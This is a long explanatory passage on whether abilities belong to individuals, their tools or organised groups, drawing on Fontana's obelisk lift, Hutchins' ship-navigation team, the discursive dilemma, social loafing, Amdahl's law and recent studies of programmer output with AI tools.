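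More people can make up the difference in power. Two hundred megawatts would run ten million brains, so the brains of a country the size of Portugal already use as much power as the data centre. But signals in those brains still travel at 30 metres per second, and the people have to talk or write to each other, which is slower still. These figures don't measure how well a machine uses its power and speed. Legg himself thinks some tasks may be so hard to compute that even a superintelligence would not be much better at them than people.

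### Who built the crane, and what drives it

One objection to crediting the crane is that people designed it and decided what to lift. The designers deserve credit for a good crane, but designing it didn't make them stronger, just as writing a chess program doesn't make the programmers grandmasters. The decision to lift explains why the stone moved that day, but not what made it possible to raise 300 tonnes.

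The objection does show that the crane can lift only under certain conditions, as was true of the man with a lever. The crane needs fuel, firm ground and a driver, and the driver needs a crane. Saying that only the crane or only the driver has the real ability treats one set of conditions as normal and ignores the other.

Measurements of output don't settle whether the person or the machine has the ability. Legg predicted in the same interview that within a few years a job that used to need 100 software engineers might need 20, all using advanced AI tools. Someone could describe the same numbers as each engineer becoming five times as productive, or as AI doing the work of 80 people.

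The more serious challenge to the human side is that machines can use tools too, as Yudkowsky told Chollet. People improved horses for centuries with selective breeding and horseshoes, but cars still replaced them. If AI systems get the same tools as people, comparing people with all their tools to AI systems with none will be misleading.

Crediting the machine rather than the person also raises a problem when the driver is an AI system. An AI system that drives a crane is no stronger than a human driver, and it could lift nothing with a broken crane. If that is a good reason to deny the human driver the ability, the AI system doesn't have it either. By the same reasoning, an AI system that uses a calculator can't be credited with the arithmetic. Someone who counts an AI system's tools as part of its ability should do the same for people. Someone who refuses in both cases will find it hard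 to justify crediting the whole crane, because neither its engine nor its cable can lift a stone without the other.

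## The view that the ability belongs to the organised group

If an engine and a cable count as parts of one crane, then the driver, the people who fasten the ropes and whoever gives the signals could count as parts of one larger system. On this view, the system can lift the stone, although neither the crane nor any person in the system can lift it alone.

One way to test this view is to keep the same people and equipment and change only how they work together. If Fontana's 907 workers had each pushed on the capstans whenever they chose, the obelisk would probably have stayed on its base or toppled over. The workers and equipment would have been the same, so the difference would have come from the organisation.

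Someone who thinks of the group as a multiplied person can accept this. In hauling, organisation mostly prevents process loss and can't make the total force greater than the sum of what the workers could each exert. The case for the organised group is stronger when its members do different things and the result isn't just more of what any one of them does.

### Finding a ship's position

The best-known study of such a group is *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995). Edwin Hutchins watched sailors work out the position of their ship, a US Navy helicopter carrier he calls the *Palau*. One person can usually do this at sea. But according to *Learning from Error* (Seifert and Hutchins), the calculations may be too much for any individual when a ship enters or leaves port, and a team takes over.

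Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe a routine that the team repeats about every three minutes. Two sailors on opposite sides of the ship look at landmarks through telescopic sights with a compass scale. They read each landmark's bearing, its direction in degrees, and report three bearings by phone to a recorder on the bridge. The recorder logs the numbers and repeats them aloud. Next to him, a plotter uses a tool like a protractor to draw each bearing as a line on the chart. Another sailor measures the depth of the water, and the navigator and an assistant supervise.

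The chart turns these directions into a position. If a lighthouse is due north of the ship, the ship must be on a line running south from the lighthouse. If a tower is also due east of the ship, the ship must be on a line running west from the tower, so it is where the two lines cross.

Two lines are therefore enough, and the third is a check. In practice the three lines form a small triangle instead of meeting at a point. A wrong bearing makes the triangle bigger, so the plotter can see that something is wrong without knowing the right answer.

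Nobody on the team does the whole calculation. The sailors at the sights only have to find the landmark and read out three digits, without having to think about what the digits mean. The plotter works with numbers that other people have read. In an earlier account, quoted in Blomberg's *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, Hutchins wrote that each step is "a trivial task for the person who performs it", but that in the right order these steps are the computation of the ship's position. He uses "computation" to mean creating information and passing it from one form to another, here from a view of a lighthouse to a number, then to a log entry and a line on a chart. That process runs through several people and instruments, so he treats the team and its equipment as what computes.

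The team is also more reliable than its members. Seifert and Hutchins found surprisingly high rates of error on the ships they observed, but the teams caught and corrected nearly all of the errors. In an invented example, each bearing has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the plotter notices 95% of the bad triangles and makes no other mistakes. The chance that at least one of three bearings is wrong is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The chance that an error gets past the plotter is 5% of that, or about 0.7%, so the finished position is much more reliable than a single bearing, which is wrong 5% of the time.

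Sailors start with the simplest jobs, such as taking bearings, and later move on to plotting. The people who check the numbers have usually done the jobs that produced them, so they have a good idea of what could have gone wrong. Seifert and Hutchins say that nobody seems to have planned this.

Hutchins claims that groups must have cognitive properties that we couldn't predict from the properties of their members. We worked out the 0.7% from the error rates of individuals, but we also needed to know that the team takes three bearings and that somebody checks the triangle. So knowing only about the individuals isn't enough to predict a group's properties, though knowing about them and their organisation may be.

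### Whether tools amplify their users

Hutchins also rejects the idea that tools increase people's mental abilities. In *Cognitive Artifacts*, he gives the example of writing something down and reading it later. The writer remembers the thing by using different skills, writing and reading. Her memory is no better than before, although it seems amplified. In a passage that McCarty (2019) reproduces in *cognitive prosthetics, expert systems*, Hutchins says the same about using a calculator to work out a ship's speed, which requires remembering a formula, matching the quantities to its terms and pressing the right keys. He thinks the expertise belongs to the person and the technology working together, not to the calculator alone.

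Whether a tool multiplies an ability or replaces it with a different one depends on the tool. A modern crane mostly replaces it. The driver doesn't pull harder than other people. She works the controls and judges distances, which are different skills from pulling. A simple lever comes closer to multiplying an ability, because the force at one end is a multiple of the force the person applies at the other.

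### Mumford's machine made of people

If people and equipment can form one system, a group with very little equipment might also be a machine. The American writer Lewis Mumford makes this argument about the builders of the Egyptian pyramids in *The First Megamachine*. He says they had no wheels, pulleys or screws for the job, only ramps and levers, yet a single slab above the burial chamber of the Great Pyramid weighed fifty tons. He thinks they must have used a machine, and that historians missed it because its parts were people.

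Mumford means this literally. He roughly follows the engineer Franz Reuleaux in defining a machine as a combination of resistant parts, each with a specialised function, that works under human control to transmit motion and perform work. He says that gangs of workers who each did one narrow job under orders meet this definition, even though they were made of bone and muscle. He calls the scribes, messengers and overseers who passed on the king's commands the machine's "transmission gear".

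Mumford estimates that 100,000 men supplied about 10,000 horsepower. That is a tenth of a horsepower, or about 75 watts, per man, so the total is just one man's power multiplied by 100,000. The accuracy of the work is better evidence for his view. He says the sides of the Great Pyramid's base are 755 feet long and differ by less than eight inches. A hundred thousand people who each knew how to drag a stone wouldn't achieve that accuracy without a design, measurements and a way to pass on instructions.

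Mumford adds that the machine was fragile and "went dead" when the king lost his authority. If so, Egypt still had workers who could haul stones but could no longer organise them into a pyramid-building force. This is a rough version of the test of keeping the people and changing the organisation, since a revolt that breaks up a kingdom changes much else too.

His description of the workers as parts with no will of their own seems exaggerated. He mentions that the men on one pyramid left their gangs' names on the blocks in red ochre, including "Vigorous Gang", which suggests they took some pride in their work.

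Calling the group a machine doesn't mean the group gets the credit. Reuleaux's definition of a machine requires human control, and Mumford says that only a divine king could have accomplished such a thing. In his account the king directs the workers roughly as a driver operates a crane, and the Pope's inscription in Rome gives a similar impression.

Michael Harrington, reviewing Mumford's theory in 1968, complained that Mumford claimed either too little or too much. If Mumford means only that the division of labour has been very important in history, everyone knew that already. If he means that building pyramids and building rockets are basically the same because both need complex organisation, he ignores important differences between them. Anyone who says that an ability belongs to the organised group faces a similar problem, because the claim has to mean more than that people get more done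 when they cooperate.

### A court that disagrees with its judges

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give a more exact argument, about what groups believe rather than what they can lift. In an example List sets out, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. Under the law, he is liable if and only if he did a certain act, X, and had a contractual obligation not to do it.

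| | Did he do X? | Was he obliged not to? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent. But if the court takes the majority's answer to every question, it will say that the defendant did X, that he was obliged not to, and that he isn't liable, which contradicts the law that all three judges accept.

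The court can avoid this by voting only on whether he is liable, in which case he wins. It can also vote on the two premises and draw the conclusion from them, in which case he loses, although two of the three judges think he should win. Pettit points out in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that any group that wants to decide by discussion faces the same choice.

Suppose the court votes on the premises. Imagine a second court where Judge 1 still answers yes to everything, but Judges 2 and 3 think that the defendant was obliged not to do X and didn't do X. The judges' opinions on liability are the same as before, one yes and two noes. But a majority now thinks he didn't do X, so this court finds him not liable. Since the two courts reach different verdicts, a court's view about liability can't depend only on its judges' views about liability.

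If there is a third requirement, for instance that the contract was valid, the court can find the defendant liable even though every judge thinks he isn't. This happens when each judge rejects a different requirement, because two of the three judges then accept each one.

A cleverer voting rule doesn't remove the problem. List and Pettit proved that, when questions are connected like the ones in the table, no rule can guarantee complete and consistent answers while meeting three conditions: it works for any consistent views the members might have, it gives every member equal weight, and it settles each question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question. Voting on the premises keeps the answers consistent by dropping the third condition, since the judges' answers about liability no longer count. Committees that appoint staff or award prizes can face the same difficulty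 whenever they have to apply several criteria.

Pettit has used the argument to defend the view that some groups have minds of their own. The example doesn't prove this, because anyone who knows the judges' answers about the premises and the rule for combining them can work out the verdict. But it does show that "the court thinks he is liable" doesn't mean the same as "most of its judges think he is liable".

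### Whether "the group did it" is shorthand

Someone could still reply that talk about groups is only shorthand, though sometimes for something complicated. "The team found the ship's position" saves us from explaining who read which number to whom. Once we have listed everything the sailors did, including what they said to each other, the team seems to have done nothing more.

Blomberg describes several objections of this kind to Hutchins. One is that the plotter knows where the ship is, and this knowledge is in his head, not literally on the chart or spread through the team. The philosopher Ronald Giere accepts this but still calls the team a cognitive system because it produces knowledge. The philosopher Robert Rupert argues that a group mind would need its own mental representations. The numbers in the log are only conventional signs that prompt thoughts in the people who read them.

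When a group is too complex to describe person by person, it is useful to speak of the group's abilities as a shorthand, but the complexity doesn't show that the shorthand refers to anything more than the individuals. A traffic jam can be very hard to trace to the decisions of individual drivers, and we still don't conclude that the jam has abilities.

A better answer is that the long description leaves out how the ability outlasts any particular crew. Seifert and Hutchins note that experienced sailors gradually leave and novices replace them, so a navigation team has to train its members while it works. After some years everyone on the bridge may be new, but the team can still bring the ship into port. A description of the jobs, the instruments and the training would explain this, but a complete list of what one crew did one morning wouldn't.

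That suggests that somebody who credits the group with the ability has to show that it survives when other competent people replace the members, and that it disappears when the organisation breaks down, even if all the members and tools are still there. The navigation team meets the first condition and very probably the second. A crowd of people who each lift a small stone doesn't meet the second, because they could lift as many stones without any organisation.

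It takes more to show that a group thinks. Blomberg considers the idea that things belong to one mind when they exchange a lot of information in ways that are hard to separate. By that standard, the navigation team looks more like several thinkers who send each other messages, because the phone line carries only a few digits at a time. He tentatively suggests looking instead for information that the whole system uses but that isn't any member's thought or message. The court that finds a defendant liable against the opinion of every judge comes fairly close to meeting this test, although all the judges know what the court has decided. The navigation team seems further from meeting it, since the plotter knows the ship's position.

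The crane dispute doesn't depend on whether groups have minds. People who say that the crane lifted the stone don't think it needed a mind to do so. Similarly, an organised group could have the ability to lift a stone even if it has no thoughts apart from those of its members.

### Groups as superintelligences

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, said in a talk at Harvard in November 2025 that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he counts corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as superintelligent because they have capabilities "that humans do not have on their own". He sees AI as another way to extend relationships between people, and thinks separating it from people makes it dangerous and less useful.

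Weyl's example is Kaizen, a Japanese approach to improving factories. Managers gave workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process, and the workers became better at improving their own part of it. This is good evidence that organisation matters. But having capabilities that individuals lack is a very low standard for superintelligence, since two people meet it when they lift a sofa that neither could lift alone. A car factory is much better than any individual at making cars, but it does not have that advantage across nearly all thinking tasks.

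In *How to build a superintelligence*, MacIver also says that groups of people are superintelligences, but he complains that we hardly ever design them as such. He describes an experiment by Nigel Cross in which people played the part of a computer that helps with design. The results were much better when the people playing the computer produced ideas and the others criticised them than the other way round. If a simple change of roles can make that much difference, there may be a lot to gain from organising groups better. MacIver admits, though, that many of the superintelligences we build are "dumb ones", which suggests he uses the word for any group that can reason.

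Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, apply the idea to the future of AI. They think it is almost certainly a mistake to expect one enormous machine mind. In their view, each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new way for many minds to work together, such as language or writing, and the next will come from billions of people and AI agents doing so. (Agents here are AI systems that can carry out tasks by themselves, and they can copy themselves, divide up a problem and combine the results.)

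One of their examples is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy. They write that the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was". The system did do things that the scribe couldn't do or explain, but that doesn't mean it understood the economy, and perhaps nobody did.

Evans and colleagues also report that AI models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1, produce something like a debate between different points of view. Training that rewarded only correct answers increased this behaviour. The researchers then encouraged the debate deliberately, and concluded from the results that it partly explains why the models do better on hard problems. This supports the idea that good reasoning has the structure of a discussion. But it weakens the contrast between a society and a single mind, because the whole discussion takes place inside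 one model. If a machine can contain its own society, intelligence can be social and still belong to one enormous machine mind.

The network scientist Petter Holme, in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, admires Evans and his colleagues but finds their argument hollow. He accepts that groups can solve problems that individuals can't, but says they also make people stupid. His example is science, where growing effort has brought diminishing returns. Perhaps, he suggests, collective intelligence got us to our present knowledge, and collective stupidity now cancels it out. AI agents that learned from us might then get stuck at the same point. He also doubts that we can learn much from human society about societies of AI agents, which may develop very differently, and he distrusts promises of breakthroughs from people with a stake in them. Evans and his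 two co-authors all work in a Google research team.

Holme offers this as a possibility and says that nobody knows which story is right. Diminishing returns in science could also have another cause, such as scientists having already solved the easier problems. But Holme is right that working together doesn't guarantee better thinking. Hutchins found in computer simulations of communicating groups that more communication isn't always better, and he says that groups don't always think better than individuals.

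The study of navigation also casts doubt on the hope that the social nature of intelligence will keep people important. Evans and colleagues write that a courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. They want similar institutions for AI agents, and expect people to remain part of them. But if an ability belongs to the organisation and survives when its members change, it might also survive when machines replace them, since a sensor could easily replace a sailor who only has to read three digits from a scale.

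## How far labour can be multiplied by numbers and tools

Lifting the stone takes a certain amount of force and energy, whoever gets the credit. We can work out how many people would be needed to supply them, and how much difference the crane makes. The calculations below use round numbers and assume an ideal crane that loses nothing to friction.

### The lift in numbers

If each person can lift 50 kilograms, lifting a 300-tonne stone would take 6,000 people, and they can't all reach it. A granite cube of that weight would be a little under five metres on each side, so only about 40 people could stand around it if each took up half a metre. An obelisk lying on its side has a longer outline, but still only about 110 people would fit around it.

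Raising 300,000 kilograms by 10 metres takes about 29 megajoules (MJ) of energy, which is the mass times gravity times the height (300,000 × 9.81 × 10 joules). A person can keep up about 75 watts, and Mumford's estimate for the pyramid builders works out to the same figure. At 0.27 MJ an hour, the lift takes about 109 person-hours. A thousand people could supply the energy in under seven minutes, or one person in 14 eight-hour days.

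People therefore have enough energy for the job but can't apply enough force. Pulleys, levers and winches solve this by trading distance for force. With gearing of 6 to 1, the workers pull in six metres of rope for every metre the stone rises, and the force on the stone is six times their pull.

| People pulling | Gearing needed | Rope to pull in | Time for the lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 to 1 | 60 km | 109 hours |
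| 10 | 600 to 1 | 6 km | 11 hours |
| 100 | 60 to 1 | 600 m | 65 minutes |
| 1,000 | 6 to 1 | 60 m | 6.5 minutes |

Lifting the stone with bare hands is a threshold task, meaning it can't be done at all with too few people. Gearing makes the task additive, but only if people can adjust it to suit their numbers. Ten times as many people can then lift the stone in a tenth of the time, and even one person can lift it eventually. On a crane with gearing fixed at 6 to 1, lifting the stone would still take at least a thousand people.

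The total energy is the same in every row of the table, and all of it comes from the people. With an engine, it would come from fuel. An ideal 50-kilowatt engine, no more powerful than a small car's, would raise the stone in about ten minutes, as fast as 667 people working at 75 watts each. A litre of diesel contains more than the 29 MJ needed, but a real engine would burn more than a litre because it wastes much of the heat. The driver would only have to move the controls, which would take no more effort for a stone twice as heavy.

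A hand-worked crane multiplies people's force but not their energy. An engine replaces the driver's energy rather than multiplying it, and some people take this as a sign that the driver is no longer just using a tool.

### Roman cranes

The Romans gained much from gearing alone. By modern estimates, the Egyptians needed about 50 men to haul a 2.5-tonne block up a pyramid ramp, or 50 kilograms per man. A Roman crane with compound pulleys and four men at its winch could lift about 3 tonnes, or 750 kilograms per man. Builders could also replace the winch with a treadwheel, a large drum that turns as people walk inside it. Two men could then lift 6 tonnes, or 3 tonnes each, which is 60 times as much as each man hauled on the ramp.

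The Romans gave up speed to do this. At 75 watts each, two men could raise 6 tonnes by at most 15 centimetres a minute, so lifting it ten metres would take over an hour. The comparison with Egypt is only rough, because a ramp is a form of gearing too, and people who drag a block up one lose much of their effort to friction.

Friction limits pulleys as well. Suppose each wheel in a set of pulleys passes on 90% of the tension in the rope. The first stretch of rope holding the load then carries 90% of the workers' pull, the next carries 81%, and so on. However many wheels the builders add, the total lifting force stays below nine times the workers' pull. To multiply the pull further, they have to connect one device to another, as Fontana did when he ran the ropes from his pulleys to capstans.

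### The obelisks in Rome and Paris

Fontana worked out the obelisk's weight because he had to know how much his castello would need to hold. Brier, in *The Secret Life of the Paris Obelisk*, thinks he may have been the first person to do this before moving an obelisk. The taper made the volume awkward to calculate, so Fontana imagined a straight column inside the stone, as wide as the obelisk's narrow end, with a wedge left over on each of the four sides. Two wedges, one of them upside down, make a regular block, whose volume is easy to calculate. His stonemasons then cut a cube of granite one palm along each side and found that it weighed 86 pounds, which gave 963,587 pounds for the whole obelisk. This is about 337 tonnes on Brier's conversion (he prints 337,255 tons, which must mean kilograms), and other writers put it nearer 330.

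By four in the afternoon on 30 April 1586, Fontana's workers had raised the 330-tonne stone 24 inches in about a dozen heaves. The lift required only about 2 MJ, which 907 people working at 75 watts each could supply in half a minute.

Another 907 people at the capstans would have made little difference to the rest of the work. After each heave everyone stopped, and carpenters drove wedges under the stone so that the ropes never had to hold the whole weight for long. One of the iron bands around the obelisk broke, and the workers replaced it with rope. Afterwards they had to remove the metal blocks that the obelisk had stood on for fifteen centuries. Two came away easily, but the other two had long spurs fixed into the pedestal with lead and took four days and nights to chip out.

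Horses also supplied some of the power. Their number varies between accounts, perhaps because the accounts describe different days. FIRSTonline's *The Rome of the obelisks* gives 75 for the April lift, while stpetersbasilica.info also gives 140 for 10 September, when Fontana set the obelisk on its new base. If each horse supplied one horsepower, equal to the work of ten people, the horses would have provided nearly half the power in April and well over half in September.

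Brier asks why Fontana's feat is so famous, since the Egyptians had put up 350-ton obelisks using ropes, ramps and rollers, but no pulleys or winches. He thinks Fontana was certainly a great organiser, but that the feat may not have been great engineering. The Egyptian case shows that simple tools can be enough if the group is large and well organised. We can't tell from it how much difference better tools make, because we don't know how many people the Egyptians used or how long they took.

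Two and a half centuries later, the French engineer Apollinaire Lebas brought an obelisk from Luxor to Paris. He calculated that friction and stiff ropes had wasted more than half the force of Fontana's men and horses, and he designed his own equipment to waste less. He also wanted to raise the obelisk with a steam engine alone, but the engine had a defective boiler and wasn't powerful enough. He went back to capstans, and 120 men used four of them to haul the obelisk up a ramp to its pedestal. On 25 October 1836, after about two weeks of preparation, 480 soldiers stood the 250-ton stone upright in three and a half hours.

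Lebas used about half as many men as Fontana and, in Brier's account, no horses. But the Paris obelisk pivoted on its base, so the pedestal carried part of the weight, whereas Fontana's workers had to lift the whole stone in April. Lebas's 480 soldiers could have supplied about 36 kilowatts between them, so a working 50-kilowatt engine, like the one in the example, could have replaced them all.

### Pulling less in a group

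Lebas could reduce friction, but he couldn't calculate how hard each soldier would push. People tend to pull less hard in a group than alone. The French agricultural engineer Max Ringelmann measured this with a rope. For decades, psychologists knew his results only through a 1927 article by Walther Moede, until Kravitz and Martin described Ringelmann's original article in *Ringelmann rediscovered* (1986).

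In figures reported by Latane (1979), people pulling alone averaged 63 kilograms. Three people together pulled 160 kilograms, or 53 each, and eight pulled 248 kilograms, or 31 each. At their solo rate, eight people would have pulled 504 kilograms, so the group lost about half its potential. Each person added beyond the third increased the total by only about 18 kilograms on average.

If the same thing happened in a much larger group, lifting our stone by hand would take about 12,000 people instead of 6,000. But we can't safely extend the figures that far, because in Ingham and his colleagues' 1974 experiment the loss had mostly levelled off by the third person.

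The loss may occur because people pull at slightly different moments or in slightly different directions, or because they don't try as hard. A second study in *The Ringelmann effect* separated these explanations by having a student pull with other people who only pretended to. Only the student was pulling, so bad timing couldn't reduce the result. FORRT's teaching summary, *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, reports that students who thought they were in a group still pulled significantly less than those who thought they were alone. So at least part of the loss comes from reduced effort, though poor timing can also contribute in real groups.

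Fontana seems to have guarded against both poor timing and lack of effort. The trumpet and bell dealt with timing. To encourage effort, he urged the workers to do their duty and led everyone in prayer before the first heave. He had also divided them among forty numbered capstans, with around twenty people at each, so a lazy team would have been much easier to spot than a lazy person in a crowd of 907.

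### The pin factory

In some kinds of work, output per person rises as the group grows. Adam Smith's example in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) is pin-making, in which one man draws out the wire, another straightens it, a third cuts it, and so on through about eighteen operations. Smith had seen a small factory where ten men, some doing two or three operations each, made more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 per man. He thought an untrained man working alone could perhaps make one pin a day and certainly not twenty.

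Ten such men working separately would make fewer than 200 pins, so the factory made at least 240 times as many. The group was therefore not simply one person multiplied by ten. Smith gave three reasons for the increase: people get quicker at a job they do all day, they save the time they would spend switching between jobs, and dividing the work into simple steps leads people to invent machines for those steps.

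But Smith's comparison changes more than the number of people. His lone worker hasn't learned the trade and doesn't know how to use its machinery. Someone trained in all eighteen operations, with the factory's equipment, would surely make far more than twenty pins, though probably fewer than 4,800. Some of the increase is due to training and tools, but we can't tell how much from Smith's figures.

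The increase in output per person also has a limit. Once eighteen people each have one operation, a nineteenth has to share somebody else's. A second factory would double the number of pins but wouldn't raise output per person further.

### Why multiplication stalls

The pin makers hardly needed to talk to each other, because each could pass on a tray of half-finished pins. Other work needs more discussion, and the number of pairs who might need to talk grows much faster than the group. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people form 45, a hundred form 4,950, and Fontana's 907 workers formed 410,871.

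If each member of a team works 40 hours a week and has to spend one of those hours talking with each colleague, a team of *n* people has 40 − (*n* − 1) hours per member left for the work itself. A team of ten gets 310 hours of work done in a week, and a team of 20 gets 420. The twenty-first member adds nothing to the total, every new member after that reduces it, and a team of 41 has no hours left for the work.

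Groups avoid this by not having everyone talk to everyone. Fontana's workers only had to listen for a trumpet and a bell, so the number of links grew in step with the number of workers. That was enough for hauling, where the only messages were to start and stop. It would be much harder to design a castello that way, because the people working on different parts need to know each other's decisions.

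The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out another limit in 1967. If workers can share a fraction *p* of a job and can't share the rest, then *n* workers will finish it faster than one worker by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

Suppose a job takes one person 100 days, and 90 of those days are work that others could share. Ten people need 9 days for the shared work and 10 for the rest, so they finish in 19 days, about 5.3 times as fast as one person. A hundred people need 10.9 days, and a thousand need 10.09. However many people help, the job can't take less than 10 days, so it can never go more than ten times as fast. Amdahl made this argument about computers with many processors, but the same limit applies to chipping out a metal block from under an obelisk, because only a few people can get near it.

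The formula also applies to tools if *n* is how many times faster a tool makes one part of the job. Even a tool that did that part instantly would leave all the other parts to do.

Amdahl's law applies to a job of fixed size, but a larger group may take on a larger job. If the ten days are spent designing a machine, the same design may work for the next stone. Tavares mentions that Fontana later moved other obelisks for the Pope, and he presumably didn't have to start from scratch each time.

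### Programmers with AI tools

Software now offers a test of these limits, because AI can write code much faster than people can. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study covered three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code while the developer works alongside them; and agents that carry out a task by themselves. It compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

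The gains shrank at nearly every step from writing code to releasing a product. The estimated increases with all three kinds of tool were as follows.

| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for the shared code) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
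| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers therefore saved 180% more sets of changes but released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as checking the code. They estimate how easily one can replace the other, on a scale where zero means the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Their estimate is 0.25, which is fairly close to fixed proportions.

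A simple version of the model shows how strict this is. If code *X* and human effort *H* matter equally, an estimate of 0.25 means that the output of the next stage is

(½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. Real agents can do better because, as Demirer and colleagues' results suggest, they also take over some of the work at later stages.

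Some of the shrinkage probably has simpler causes. AI can write long programs where short ones would do, so seventeen times as many lines isn't seventeen times as much useful work. A major new version and a minor correction each count as one release, so developers could be releasing better software without releasing it much more often. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly. They found that new apps had become more common in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of them.

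The gains can be larger inside a single company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the engineers' productivity within a year. The officer measured this by the number of pull requests each engineer got into the shared code. The firm paid for unlimited use of AI tools.

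The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept growing as they used it more. The more cautious estimate by He and colleagues, which removes changes that affected everyone in the same month, is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The typical pull request also got bigger, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces. They worked slightly more days, but this explains at most a fifth of the gain.

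The firm's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

In Amdahl's terms, the firm had a stage it couldn't speed up enough, so it did less of that stage and gave much of the rest to machines. This seems to have done no obvious harm, since the share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, and they didn't have to fix AI-written code unusually often in the following two weeks. But He and colleagues warn that these measures can miss defects and are a poor guide to whether the code will be hard to maintain. If the automated reviews are good enough, the firm did get more from each engineer, but otherwise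 part of the increase is work that somebody will have to do later.

The gain was also uneven and expensive. AI use was associated with a 44% increase in output on newer code, but only 12% on code collections from before 2022, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Because the firm was unusually keen on AI, He and colleagues treat their results as closer to an upper limit than to an average.

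Less careful checking may not be entirely due to AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter. Humans typically reviewed those with signs of AI use about 8 percentage points less often, but the difference disappeared when contributors were weighted appropriately. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of pull request, including those with no sign of AI. Perhaps AI-written code leaves reviewers less time for other code, or perhaps some of the apparently human code was also AI-written, since developers can use AI without leaving a trace.

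Both studies of developers' output use data from no later than spring 2026, and AI tools have improved since. If newer tools can check and release code reliably, the stages that people still do will limit output less. The firm would then get more software from the same number of engineers, but the engineers would do a smaller share of the work.

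## How far thinking can be multiplied by adding people

Extra programmers can produce more software, but some jobs need only one right answer, and finding it twice is no better than finding it once. Adding people to such an any-member task still helps because it raises the chance that someone succeeds. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

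When *p* is 5%, a group of 20 has a 64% chance of including someone who solves the problem. It takes 45 people to reach 90% and 90 to reach 99%. When *p* is 0.1%, it takes about 2,300 people to reach 90%. When *p* is zero, the group's chance is zero however many people join. For example, a stadium full of people who know no Hungarian can't translate a Hungarian poem in an afternoon.

The formula usually overestimates how well real groups perform. It treats each person's failure as independent of everyone else's, and it counts the group as successful whenever one member has the answer, even if the others ignore it.

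### Shared blind spots and missed answers

People with similar training tend to get stuck in the same places. Suppose half the problems on a test need a trick that nobody in the group has learned, and each person has a 10% chance of solving each of the others. Each person solves 5% of the problems on average, but a group of 20 solves only 44%, compared with 64% if each person had an independent 5% chance on every problem. Adding more people without the trick can't get the group past 50%, so one newcomer who knows it would help more than a thousand who don't.

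Groups also fail to adopt right answers that a member has already found, as the aircrews did when they ignored their gunners. If the group of 20 adopts a right answer only three times out of four, its chance of success falls from 64% to 48%. Groups lose more answers this way when the answers are hard to check. Anyone can try a suggested combination on a lock, but checking a long mathematical proof may take nearly as much skill as writing it.

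Voting is a poor substitute for checking when most people are wrong. Suppose 1,001 people vote independently on which of two chess moves is better. If each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time. At 45%, the majority will be right less than 0.1% of the time, even though about 450 people will vote for the better move.

Averaging people's estimates has a similar weakness. AI Impacts mentions a 1924 study by Gordon in which the average of a group's guesses about an object's weight was better than individual guesses, and larger groups did better than smaller ones. Averaging works because random errors cancel out, but it doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. If each guess has a typical random error of 10 kilograms and everyone also tends to guess 3 kilograms too high, averaging a hundred guesses reduces the random error to 1 kilogram but doesn't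 reduce the shared error of 3 kilograms.

### Shaw's puzzles

In 1932 the psychologist Marjorie Shaw compared 21 students working alone with five groups of four on three puzzles. In one, three jealous husbands and their wives have to cross a river in a boat that holds three people. Only the husbands can row, and no wife may be with another man unless her husband is there. In another, missionaries and cannibals have to cross a river. In the third, the solver moves a stack of discs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

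Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, checked her results against the any-member formula.

| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Groups that solved it | Share of groups the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husbands and wives | 3 of 21 (14%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 46% |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 (0%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0% |
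| Discs | 2 of 21 (10%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 33% |

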